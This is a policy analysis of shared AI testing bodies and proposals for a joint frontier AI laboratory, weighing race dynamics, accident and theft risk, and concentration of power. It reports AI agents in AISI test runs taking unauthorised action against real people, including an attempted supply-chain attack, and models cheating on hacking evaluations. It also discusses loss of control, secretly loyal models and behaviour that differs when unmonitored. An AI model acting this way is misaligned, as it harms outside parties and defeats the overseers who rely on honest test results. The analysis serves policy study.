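AISI is a national body with a much narrower scope than the AI Safety Project, but its recent work shows what expensive test equipment can achieve. Its hardest practice network, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority, reviewed the design.

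In its earlier ranges, the AI Security Institute had planted a route for models to find. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range had stronger security controls and no planted route. A model could succeed only by finding a weakness that the designers had not meant to leave.

GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of five hours and $50 come from the fastest run.

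Twelve runs are enough for a strong conclusion here because, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes out of 12 rule out any success rate below about 78 percent under the conditions of the test. It takes only a handful of trials to show that a model can do something dangerous, but thousands to show that it almost never does. Running Zero Energy 30,000 times at $168 per run would cost about $5 million and take more than 50 years of total running time, spread across many parallel copies.

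Most of the money went on building the range, the network that the model attacks. Twelve runs at the typical price come to about $2,000, which almost any research group could afford, but very few groups could spend five months building a range. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it within days, so nobody could have started building a comparable range when the model arrived and finished in time. The need to build ranges in advance is a better argument for a permanent testing body than the cost of repeated runs, because permanent staff can have the equipment ready before anyone needs it.

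Testing equipment becomes obsolete as models improve. No model completed The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, until April 2026. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it on first use. A laboratory therefore has to keep paying for new ranges. This favours pooling, because five countries with separate laboratories would each have to replace their own.

The result is narrower than the headlines suggested. AISI switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the test did not measure what a member of the public could do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits that AISI disclosed. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave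 the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no login details. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside the network and from inside it separately. It regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

### When a test goes wrong

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities creates its own risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing test range with a new one. During this routine exercise, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A follow-up investigation examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services it relies on.

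The episode supports large-scale testing. If a behaviour appears in 1 out of 100 runs, ten runs have about a 10 percent chance of revealing it and 122 runs have about a 71 percent chance. AISI argued that it exists to uncover such behaviour in a controlled setting, before companies deploy more capable models widely. But the agents reached people outside the range, so the control was incomplete. In October AISI described how it had tightened its testing environment and what work remained. The Zero Energy runs in November had no internet access.

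Pooling could help with containment, because one well-guarded site is easier to staff and inspect than 20 amateur ones. It would also put many countries' most hazardous tests behind the same defences, so a mistake there could do more damage. On balance, pooling still looks safer for such tests, provided the laboratory secures the site before it runs more of them.

### Measuring persuasion

Some tests need many people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds more effectively than skilled humans. AISI supported the work and employs several of the researchers. The four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the team registered its plans in advance.

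In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale of 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics. Persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards, they rated the position again.

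The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Its lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers and 8.2 points over ordinary online workers. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive.

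The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without this restriction and about 12 with it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, the effect on donations was no longer detectable. AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months, and the effect of human persuaders had disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers talking by text with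 strangers, so trusted friends or face-to-face campaigners might do better against AI than these persuaders did.

A smaller study would probably have been inconclusive. The team aimed for about 1,000 conversations in each human group, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the lead over elite debaters ran from 3.1 to 6.1 points. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with a tenth of the conversations the interval would have been about three times as wide, running from roughly zero to nine points. Ten small teams working separately could each have reported no clear difference.

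Yet the study did not need one large laboratory. Its researchers came from Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and AISI, and they used commercial models that required no special permission or supercomputer. The study did need money, a custom website for matching people in real time, and someone to organise debaters, canvassers and thousands of volunteers around one design. A public body could provide these by funding and coordinating a few big experiments, while most of the researchers stayed at their universities.

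### Shared blind spots

The obvious objection to central testing is that if there is only one tester, nobody else catches its mistakes. Repeating a test does not fix a mistake in the test itself. The configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models the same head start in every run, so another thousand runs would have made the results more precise without removing the error.

Other errors are harder to notice. A tester that limits computing power too tightly will underestimate every model it examines. Overlooking cheating leads to overestimates, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test can earn a high score without having the ability the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

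The best reply is to have a second body repeat the important tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, shows why. Irregular also found a sharp increase in hacking ability and judged that attackers could use the model to threaten real systems. But in its tests the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The two may mean different things by "hardened", or the head start and missing security team in AISI's test may explain the difference. Irregular measured how well the model avoids detection too, which Zero Energy could not test without a security team. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. A government relying on AISI alone would not know that the newer model, though much better at breaking in,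 was hardly any better at staying hidden.

Replication works only if the second body does something different. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found it behind the leading American models in hacking ability. A joint test shares costs and brings in more reviewers, but if both bodies use the same test range, its flaws affect both bodies' results. An international network of testing bodies met in Seoul that month to agree on good practice. Common practice makes results easier to compare, but it could also spread one body's mistakes to the others.

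A second, independent test of each model is affordable. In the worked example, two laboratories that each build their own test cost $8 million, the same as five small bodies that divide up the models, and every model gets two different examinations instead of one. The economics therefore favour a few large testing bodies over either a single global one or many small ones. The second body also has to be free to disagree in public, and neither should depend on the developer whose model it is testing.

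Secrecy makes replication harder. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and analysis code, so outsiders can check the statistics, but they released only 24 example conversations because AISI does not share transcripts with third parties. AISI has sensible reasons for this policy. Transcripts often contain personal data, and those labelled with how far they changed someone's mind could help train a more persuasive model. But a sceptic who suspects the researchers misclassified the AI's claims cannot reread the full set of conversations, and would have to recruit people and run new ones.

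## The case for one joint laboratory at the frontier

A testing body examines models that companies have already built. It cannot stop a company from rushing the next one, and it has no models of its own to share. People who find that inadequate propose a joint frontier laboratory.

Supporters hope a joint laboratory would calm the race between developers, leave fewer organisations able to cause an accident, spread the benefits of AI, and make Europe less dependent on foreign companies. It can calm the race or reduce the number of risky developers only if it is exclusive or close to it, but it can share benefits or serve European independence while the companies carry on as before. Much of the disagreement among supporters comes from this difference.

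### Four proposals

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes two institutions that would support each other. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), a summary of his grant project, describes an International AI Agency that would monitor how countries use compute, and a "CERN for AI" that would centralise frontier training in one facility. Limits on chip imports would give the agency its power. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute. The facility would share its models with the world under the agency's supervision.

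The parts of Belfield's proposal depend on one another. Without inspectors, no member could be sure that another wasn't secretly training a rival model. Without the import limits, a country could refuse to sign and lose nothing. Without the shared facility, countries would give up frontier training and get little in return. The facility is exclusive in effect, since centralising frontier training means that nobody does it elsewhere. Countries cannot currently check how others build their most powerful models, and the facility is meant to address this problem.

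Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the biggest obstacle to the idea is that nobody has written a detailed plan that looks feasible and suits the interests of companies and governments. He sketched one in which a small but growing coalition of companies and governments would first design chips and data centres that are extremely hard to break into. He puts security first because thieves would probably steal anything the coalition built before it had secured its machines. The coalition would then accelerate safety research, agree on a plan for building more capable models, and build models far more intelligent than humans. Finally, it would distribute the results around the world, often as weaker versions of the main model.

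Brundage proposes a joint laboratory to solve two problems. He argues that companies compete too closely to take their time over safety, and that the best safety and security experts are scattered among them. The laboratory would be nearly exclusive because it would have a large lead over other projects. He leaves open whether competing with it would be illegal, and he would leave smaller and slower AI projects alone.

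The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, proposes a European laboratory that would work alongside the companies. In its 2024 report, *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues start from the premise that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI trustworthy. They think companies are unlikely to find out, because most of them copy one another's strategies. The laboratory would instead run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour. CFG's later blueprint gives the laboratory the mission "to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up useful applications. At least a quarter of its compute and staff spending would go to foundational research, which managers might otherwise neglect in favour of quick results. CFG would accept about one programme in ten succeeding.

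Juijn and colleagues want all the researchers in one "talent hub", ideally in a well-connected city that people enjoy living in. They would put the chips on one to five campuses with plenty of land and clean power. Chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly, so spreading them across all the member countries would slow large training runs badly.

The proposed budget is €30–35 billion over three years. The central estimate of €31.5 billion includes €13 billion for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, €5 billion to connect them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year. The rest covers energy and other running costs. Whether this would be enough depends on how fast AI companies keep expanding.

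The fourth proposal, from the Italian physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi, is for a European CERN for AI. Contucci, Parisi and colleagues (2025) launched it in *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* at a round table in Bologna on 9 October 2025. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, four of the best-known researchers in the field, signed the manifesto. The proposal was in the Italian news in August 2026. Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa* (2026), which summarises a comment piece from a Bergamo news site, describes it without giving a budget or timetable.

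Contucci and colleagues want a much smaller centre than Belfield or Brundage does, to keep researchers in Europe and give them independence from corporate and political agendas. It would be non-exclusive, with a compact permanent staff, visiting scientists, freedom to publish and computing power that grows in stages, partly by using machines Europe already has. It would study why AI systems work, and they compare this research to thermodynamics, which improved the steam engine. The centre is a joint frontier laboratory only in a loose sense, because they favour small and medium-sized teams working on efficient models.

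Their idea has some official backing in Italy. The Accademia dei Lincei's *«Incontri Interdisciplinari» Presentazione Centro Europeo per intelligenza artificiale* (2026) lists Parisi and Anna Maria Bernini, the research minister, among the speakers at a February 2026 presentation. Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that scientists were still debating the proposal at a conference in Gubbio in September. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, no earlier attempt at an "AI CERN" had CERN's institutional and political weight.

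| Proposal | Exclusive? | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's facility and agency | Yes, in effect | Countries cannot verify how others train frontier models |
| Brundage's coalition | Nearly, through a large lead | Close competition and scattered safety expertise |
| CFG's European laboratory | No | Untrustworthy AI and Europe's dependence on foreign companies |
| Parisi and Contucci's research centre | No | Poor scientific understanding of AI and the loss of European researchers |

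### Why a calmer race needs a large lead

A developer in a race has a reason to shorten its safety work, because a rival that tests less can release first. No developer wants to be the only one that tests for an extra month, even if every developer might prefer that they all did.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. It argues that a country racing towards AI far more intelligent than people risks being overtaken anyway, provoking a war, or losing control of the AI. The risk of losing control was absent from past arms races, and it grows if the competitors keep weakening their safety practices to stay ahead.

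Suppose five companies are within two months of each other, and the leader finds a flaw that will take eight months to fix. If it stops, all four rivals pass it. A joint laboratory with a twelve-month lead could stop for the same eight months and still be four months ahead. Brundage calls this "breathing room". He adds that a huge lead would discourage recklessness elsewhere, because a small project could not catch up even if it ignored safety completely.

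A non-exclusive laboratory level with the companies would provide no such room. The companies would be as close to each other as before, with one more competitor to watch. Even a laboratory slightly ahead would have the same problem as the leading company.

A laboratory with a twelve-month lead can also pause for only that long before it has to resume work or lose the lead. Brundage accepts that the number and competence of the outsiders limit how long it could pause. Belfield's import limits could in principle work for longer, since they would keep outsiders from getting the chips they need to catch up, but only while exporting countries enforced them and no excluded country learned to make its own chips.

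Brundage expects pooling to speed up progress, and he acknowledges this as a further difficulty. Each company now has much less than half of the relevant computing power and probably knows useful tricks that the others don't, so combining them would produce stronger models sooner. He wants security and safety work done before that happens. He also suspects that even a fairly reckless version of pooling might be safer than letting companies continue without a common plan. His argument relies heavily on that claim, which is mostly a judgement about how badly the present course will go.

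Some of the time gained by a lead may be useless if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability. A coalition a year ahead can use its better model to defend against a weaker one, and in many areas that may be enough. But if a model at a certain level could help someone build a biological weapon that nobody knows how to stop, outsiders would still reach that level a year later. Brundage thinks defences outside AI, such as physical protection against germs, would help, but he considers the question unresolved.

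Whether a joint laboratory calms the race also depends on who joins. A merger of all the American companies would end the race among them but could intensify the one with China. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to reach human-level AI first. Such a programme could also be one large government-backed laboratory, but its purpose would be to win the race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem intent on such a race and that the United States should avoid provoking one.

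Brundage proposes a civilian project, explained to the public, that the United States would lead and China would eventually join. He thinks both countries might take part if the early security work went well and the coalition was open about it, though he admits that trust between them is very low. The argument that a joint laboratory would reduce racing is much weaker without China, because the United States would still face the rival whose progress worries it most.

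### The accident calculation

Sastry and colleagues argue that each extra developer adds risk. If n developers each have an independent chance p of causing a serious accident over some period, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n.

If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 percent. A joint laboratory that replaced all five would reduce this risk only if its own chance of an accident were below 9.6 percent. It could be more than four times as likely to have an accident as a single developer and still be an improvement.

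The 2 percent figure is invented, and nobody has a reliable one to replace it. The threshold also depends a good deal on the other assumptions.

| Assumption about the five companies | Chance of at least one accident, which the joint laboratory must stay below |
|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2% each | 9.6% |
| Competition doubles each company's risk to 4% | 18.5% |
| About half of each company's 2% comes from a flaw they all share | 5.9% |
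| All of each company's 2% comes from a shared flaw | 2% |

The case for the joint laboratory is stronger in the second row, because a laboratory under less pressure would avoid the extra risk that competition creates. The case is weaker in the rows on shared flaws. If all five companies train models with the same faulty method, they will tend to fail together, so having five of them adds little to the chance of a failure. Juijn and colleagues describe the companies' approaches as "strongly correlated". If they are right, 9.6 percent is too high a threshold, and a joint laboratory that used the same method would mostly reproduce the flaw.

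The formula also assumes that risk depends on the number of organisations, but it may depend on the number of training runs instead. If the joint laboratory carried out the same five runs that the companies would have, at 2 percent each, its total risk would be the same 9.6 percent. The merger would reduce risk only if the laboratory skipped duplicate runs or made each run safer. This is probably the most important qualification, because a laboratory with all the companies' chips and staff would be under pressure to use them.

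Brundage argues that a joint laboratory would make runs safer. Today the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. In a joint laboratory they would work on the same system, and teams that now compete would attack each other's models to find weaknesses. He also wants governments and the public to discuss how much risk is acceptable before the laboratory builds anything much stronger. His example is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which is 20,000 times smaller than 2 percent. If a laboratory could show that its risk was anywhere near that low, the exact threshold would not matter, but no current method of assessing AI models comes close to showing this.

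A joint laboratory would have more computing power than any one company, so its model could be more capable and its accidents worse. If five companies each had a 2 percent chance of an accident, they would cause 0.1 accidents on average. If an accident at the joint laboratory did three times as much harm, the laboratory would reduce the expected harm only if its chance of an accident were below about 3.3 percent. Adjusting for the size of accidents matters when society could survive and learn from them, but if one ended civilisation, the number and size of any others would hardly matter.

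Theft could undo much of the gain, since someone who copied the weights would become another developer, probably a careless one. Brundage therefore wants the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a system could plausibly resist most top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Juijn and colleagues would apply levels three and four to sensitive work at their proposed European laboratory and raise them later if needed. The lower levels make some sense because that laboratory would start behind the companies, and whoever wanted the strongest model would probably try to steal one from them.

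The benefit also depends on how many of the five companies the joint laboratory absorbs. If it absorbed three, it would reduce the overall risk only if its own chance of an accident stayed below 5.9 percent, because the other two companies would continue as before. If it absorbed none and had a 2 percent risk of its own, there would be six developers, and the chance of at least one accident would rise to 11.4 percent.

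### Getting rivals to join

Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars may not be willing to hand over their most valuable work. Import limits like Belfield's might persuade countries to join, but companies whose governments already have plenty of chips need another reason to take part.

Brundage suggests several reasons why companies might support a joint laboratory. A company may come to expect that governments will otherwise regulate it severely or nationalise it, and prefer a project it can help design. Chip makers and builders could earn a great deal from secure data centres. Some executives may also think a joint laboratory is right. Countries would get access to the models, a say in how the laboratory used them, and less need to spend on military AI to keep up with one another.

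He would begin with small steps. One company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 percent. Members could also sign conditional commitments, which bind nobody until enough others have signed, so no company would have to give up computing power alone. Governments might have to relax competition law, which has no exception for safety.

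This is a sensible first step, but it is less convincing as a way to build the full laboratory. Giving up 1 percent of its chips has little effect on a company, which can still compete using the other 99 percent. The laboratory delivers its main safety benefits only once companies have contributed so much that they can no longer build frontier models alone. A conditional commitment would help them reach that point, provided that each company could verify what the others were doing with their remaining chips, and Belfield's inspectors would be useful for that verification.

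Brundage also leaves open how members would divide the revenue from their inventions, which is probably the first thing companies would ask about. He has developed the idea beyond a slogan, but by his own standard it still lacks a plan that companies could evaluate.

He compares his proposal with the Baruch Plan, the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and concedes that his might fail in the same way. He sees two reasons for hope. AI began in private companies rather than in the military, and the chip supply chain has very few suppliers at some points. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce the most advanced chips. But China is trying hard to build its own supply chain, so the leverage that comes from having so few suppliers may not last.

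### Sharing benefits

Brundage thinks that superhuman AI would expose everyone to risk, including people who never agreed to its development, and that everyone deserves a share of what it produces. The laboratory could use its best model to work on problems such as new medicines and publish the results. It could offer limited remote access to that model and freer access to weaker ones. It could also install models in secure data centres abroad. It could even publish some models' weights, but it could not reverse that decision.

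These arguments do not require the laboratory to be exclusive. A European laboratory could share what it made while American companies continued to sell their own models. Juijn and colleagues propose that it give outside researchers its datasets and open findings, and let European businesses build products on its closed models through remote access. The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues could buy models instead of training them. If a government's only aim is to get AI to people who lack it, buying is likely to be quicker and cheaper than founding a laboratory.

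Shared benefits also matter to an exclusive laboratory because they are what it can offer countries that give up frontier training. Those countries would want assurance that a new government in the host state could not withdraw their access, especially if there were no other supplier. Brundage's general answer is to keep the AI in one place but spread decisions about it widely, which would require safeguards.

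The proposals also differ on who would benefit. Belfield and Brundage intend the benefits for the whole world. The Centre for Future Generations would start with countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and might later admit others in lower tiers. A poor country outside Europe would have little reason to prefer that arrangement to buying from an American company.

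### European autonomy

Juijn and colleagues point out that Europe's AI companies depend on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for large-scale computing, and that many European researchers leave. The Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's science academy, blames fragmentation and dependence on foreign infrastructure for holding back European research. A European laboratory would give governments a supplier they control, some people who know how to build a large model, and influence over AI. The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europe will struggle to shape AI through rules for companies based elsewhere.

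The argument for European independence does not require limiting frontier training to a single laboratory, and is hard to reconcile with such a limit. Europe would gain independence by adding its own frontier developer, whereas Belfield's plan would require Europe to stop frontier training at home and rely on a shared facility. Governments that had spent €30 billion on independence might be unwilling to give it up for a world laboratory a few years later, so the European proposal is not obviously a first step towards a global one.

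The independence would also be partial. More than 40 percent of CFG's estimated cost is for chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government can restrict their export. Juijn and colleagues prefer owning chips to renting them because a foreign cloud provider could withdraw its service. Chips Europe already owned would keep working, but Europe would still need US permission to buy the next generation.

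### One more racer

The most obvious objection to a non-exclusive laboratory is that it would make the race worse. A laboratory with €30 billion and thousands of well-paid staff would hire from the companies, buy from the same chip makers and give its rivals another reason to hurry.

Defenders of a joint laboratory can reply that it need not enter the AI race, because it could specialise in safety. Juijn and colleagues advise Europe against trying to beat American companies at their own methods. They want Europe to pursue work that those companies neglect. If that work succeeded, the companies could adopt the results.

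The earlier figures suggest that such a laboratory could offset its own risk much more easily if it stayed away from the frontier. If it trained frontier models and had a 2 percent accident risk, it would have to reduce each of the five companies' risk from 2 percent to about 1.6 percent to leave the total unchanged. If it kept to less dangerous models and had a 0.5 percent risk, reducing the companies' risk to 1.9 percent would be enough, and safety research that the companies used might well do that.

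The European proposals leave room for work at the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations wants a laboratory designed to "one day responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities" on the world's most advanced systems, and to improve Europe's competitiveness from the start. The laboratory's programmes would include large general-purpose models. Contucci and colleagues prefer small teams, but they also want Europe to match the state of the art elsewhere. A finance minister asked to justify the budget would probably care more about those goals than about findings that American companies could use for free.

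There are also good scientific reasons to build large models. Some safety problems may appear only in very capable models, and researchers who have never trained one may propose methods that don't work at scale. The laboratory could reduce the conflict by borrowing companies' models, as the proposed AI Safety Project would, or by studying public models slightly behind the frontier. Its founding rules could also cap the compute used for a single training run, relative to the largest runs companies have already completed. Companies would then know that the laboratory could not overtake them, and its staff would have less reason to hurry. But it would no longer be a frontier laboratory, and governments that had funded it to gain European autonomy might object to its commitment to stay behind.

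## The case against concentrating AI capability in one place

Some people would oppose even a well-funded joint frontier laboratory with careful staff, because they think no single institution should hold the most capable AI. They worry that it would be too powerful, a valuable target, and dependent on politicians, and that it might commit to a wrong method.

AI capability can be concentrated in one organisation or at one site. A joint laboratory could have data centres in ten countries, while five rival companies could rent space in the same building. Spreading computers across several sites reduces the risk from a missile strike, but it does little to stop an organisation from abusing its power or choosing the wrong research priorities.

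Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having one Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do nearly all the work people do, with having several. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might prepare for very capable AI, guesses that merging Western AGI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It is very uncertain about this, and thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

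### Power without rivals

If a company misuses its best model today, competitors with similar models have the expertise to recognise the misuse and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes each company to sell good models soon and cheaply, which limits how long it can keep its strongest one to itself. Employees who object can resign and join a rival. Courts can hear cases against the company, and competition law generally works against monopolies.

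An exclusive laboratory would have no rivals, so most of these checks would disappear. Forethought adds that the laboratory would probably grow closer to the government, because a president can be much more involved in one project than in five. The government would then be both the laboratory's partner and the main institution able to restrain it, and official secrecy could keep evidence of abuse out of court.

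Anyone seizing power has usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. If the laboratory's AI could do much of their work, a small group with sole control of it would need fewer people to cooperate. Forethought fears that this could lead to a coup and a permanent dictatorship. It is particularly concerned about secret loyalties, where a model appears to serve everyone but its makers have trained it to favour one person or group.

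Having fewer outside experts would make a model's secret loyalty harder to find. If each of five teams independently had a 30 percent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one team would succeed is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. The real difference between five teams and one is probably smaller, because competitors see a model's answers but rarely its weights, and several teams may use the same tests. A government could also bring five outside teams into a single laboratory, but it would choose those teams and could dismiss them, which it cannot do with independent competitors.

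Supporters of a joint laboratory can answer that good rules would limit its power. Forethought considers rules that would let many companies adapt the laboratory's models and compete to sell access to them, and let outsiders see what the models can do and how the laboratory assesses risk. The law could also forbid the laboratory to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A company that stops selling its models loses income, but an exclusive laboratory that stopped sharing its models would face consequences only if someone were strong enough to enforce the rules.

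A more promising design would restrict the laboratory to safety testing and the first, most expensive stage of training. The laboratory would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would limit how far the laboratory could get ahead of everyone else, so the design would depend less on the good intentions of whoever runs it. However, sending powerful models to several companies would give thieves more places to steal them from.

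Another answer is to divide control among countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members would ban frontier training outside the project. Each would demand checks because it would fear domination by the others. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a coalition of democracies would be less likely to move towards dictatorship than one country acting alone. The members would also have a say in the principles that guide the model's behaviour, which should rule out loyalty to any one country or person.

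The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone, but major ones would need wider support. Forethought tentatively prefers this plan to a purely American project. When it compares the plan with well-regulated private development, it lists concentration of power among its main worries. It has also become more hesitant since first writing the proposal.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also considers the possibility that AI progress is so fast that the first project to reach AGI becomes a de facto world government. It concludes that a coalition of democracies should run the project under explicitly temporary rules and give other countries major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. An opponent could accept the same prediction and conclude that nobody should build the project. Forethought has suggested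 limiting the monopoly to the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and leaving others free to develop AI for uses such as forecasting. That would give the laboratory less power, but Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the abilities this way.

Sastry and colleagues warn that a CERN for AI could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and doubt that existing proposals would govern it well. They also see an advantage in building it gradually, because countries could match one another's investments and withhold money when they had concerns about safety or security. As contributions grew, it would become less likely that a member was hiding another project of the same size. Gradual funding could help governments trust one another at the start, but it would do less to protect citizens from a laboratory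 that all the governments supported. Withholding the next payment might also achieve little once the laboratory had a model that could earn money or do its own research.

### A single target

An exclusive laboratory would have the most valuable model weights in the world. A hostile state would gain more by stealing them than by robbing any one company today, so it would probably assign better spies and start earlier, perhaps before the laboratory had finished its defences. One successful theft would end the lead that is meant to give the laboratory time for safety work.

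On the other hand, Forethought accepts that, other things being equal, a single project would be more secure, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and closer help from the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND research suggesting that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

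The arithmetic for accidents also applies to theft. If five companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent. A single laboratory with a 40 percent chance of theft would be slightly safer overall, despite being four times as easy to rob as each company. But thieves choose their targets, so merging the companies would change the 10 percent figure. Some weaknesses increase with the number of organisations and others with the number of employees and buildings, so a merged project much larger than the old companies combined could be harder to protect. A government could also defend several companies without merging them, or make them meet high security standards at their own expense.

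Forethought's most useful distinction is between theft by criminals or weaker states and theft by China. Stronger defences would probably keep out criminals and weaker states. But China is among the most capable possible thieves, and a single American project would give it more reason to try. Merging projects is therefore more likely to stop dangerous models spreading widely than to stop China obtaining them. The security argument for a single laboratory should persuade someone worried about terrorists with biological weapons more than someone worried about losing a lead over China.

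The Intelsat plan would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, possibly using Shamir's secret sharing. This method turns a secret, such as the key that unlocks the weights, into a point on a curve and gives each member a different point on it. If enough members combine their points, they can reconstruct the curve and recover the key, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

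The plan names nine founding members. Suppose any five of them could recover the key, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing its share to a thief. The thief would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of collecting at least five shares. The method would also prevent the host country from unlocking a stored model without other members' consent, which partly addresses the objection about power. But a computer needs the weights in usable form to run the model, so a thief or the host government would target the working copy, which the divided key does not protect.

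A rival could also attack the data centres physically. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would start a war over a programme that still looked harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Each side might also misjudge the other's progress, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

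To reduce this danger, Forethought would place half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down all the data centres. It would also share profits and access to models with outside countries that followed the rules, to give them less reason to steal or attack. Forethought admits that the United States might reject the switches. A milder version would let each country destroy only its own share of the chips. Any shutdown switch also adds the risk that an enemy could gain control of it and stop the whole project.

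### One programme and one mistake

Experts disagree about whether controlling AI more capable than people will be fairly easy or nearly impossible, and nobody knows which methods will work. A laboratory's managers must still decide who gets its chips, and they will tend to favour the method that works best on current models. Researchers who need chips will move towards that method, and those who disagree will have no other frontier laboratory to join. If the method fails only in much more capable models, nobody will have a comparable model built another way that could reveal the problem in time.

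Forethought also expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative, which could offset some of the speed gained from pooling chips. People who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome this, but bureaucracy would also slow safety research, and it is a poor substitute for deciding when to stop development.

One remedy is to run several programmes inside the laboratory. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to safety, with teams merging only if one direction looks particularly promising. If each programme had a one in ten chance of success, the rate the Centre for Future Generations would accept, three independent programmes would have a 27 percent chance of at least one success, and ten would have a 65 percent chance. But splitting the chips equally among ten programmes could leave all of them too small.

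Programmes that share managers, tests and a budget are also less independent than competing companies, because a director who loses faith in nine of them can close all nine. But if the companies' methods are as alike as Juijn and colleagues think, a laboratory that deliberately funded unusual ones could begin with more variety than exists now. The risk of losing that variety would grow once one programme had produced the best model and had a claim to most of the chips.

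Rivals can also push one another to be safer. Forethought suggests that they have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them. But customer demand only helps if customers can tell which product is safer. Most can notice that a chatbot is rude or unreliable, but few could detect that it behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored.

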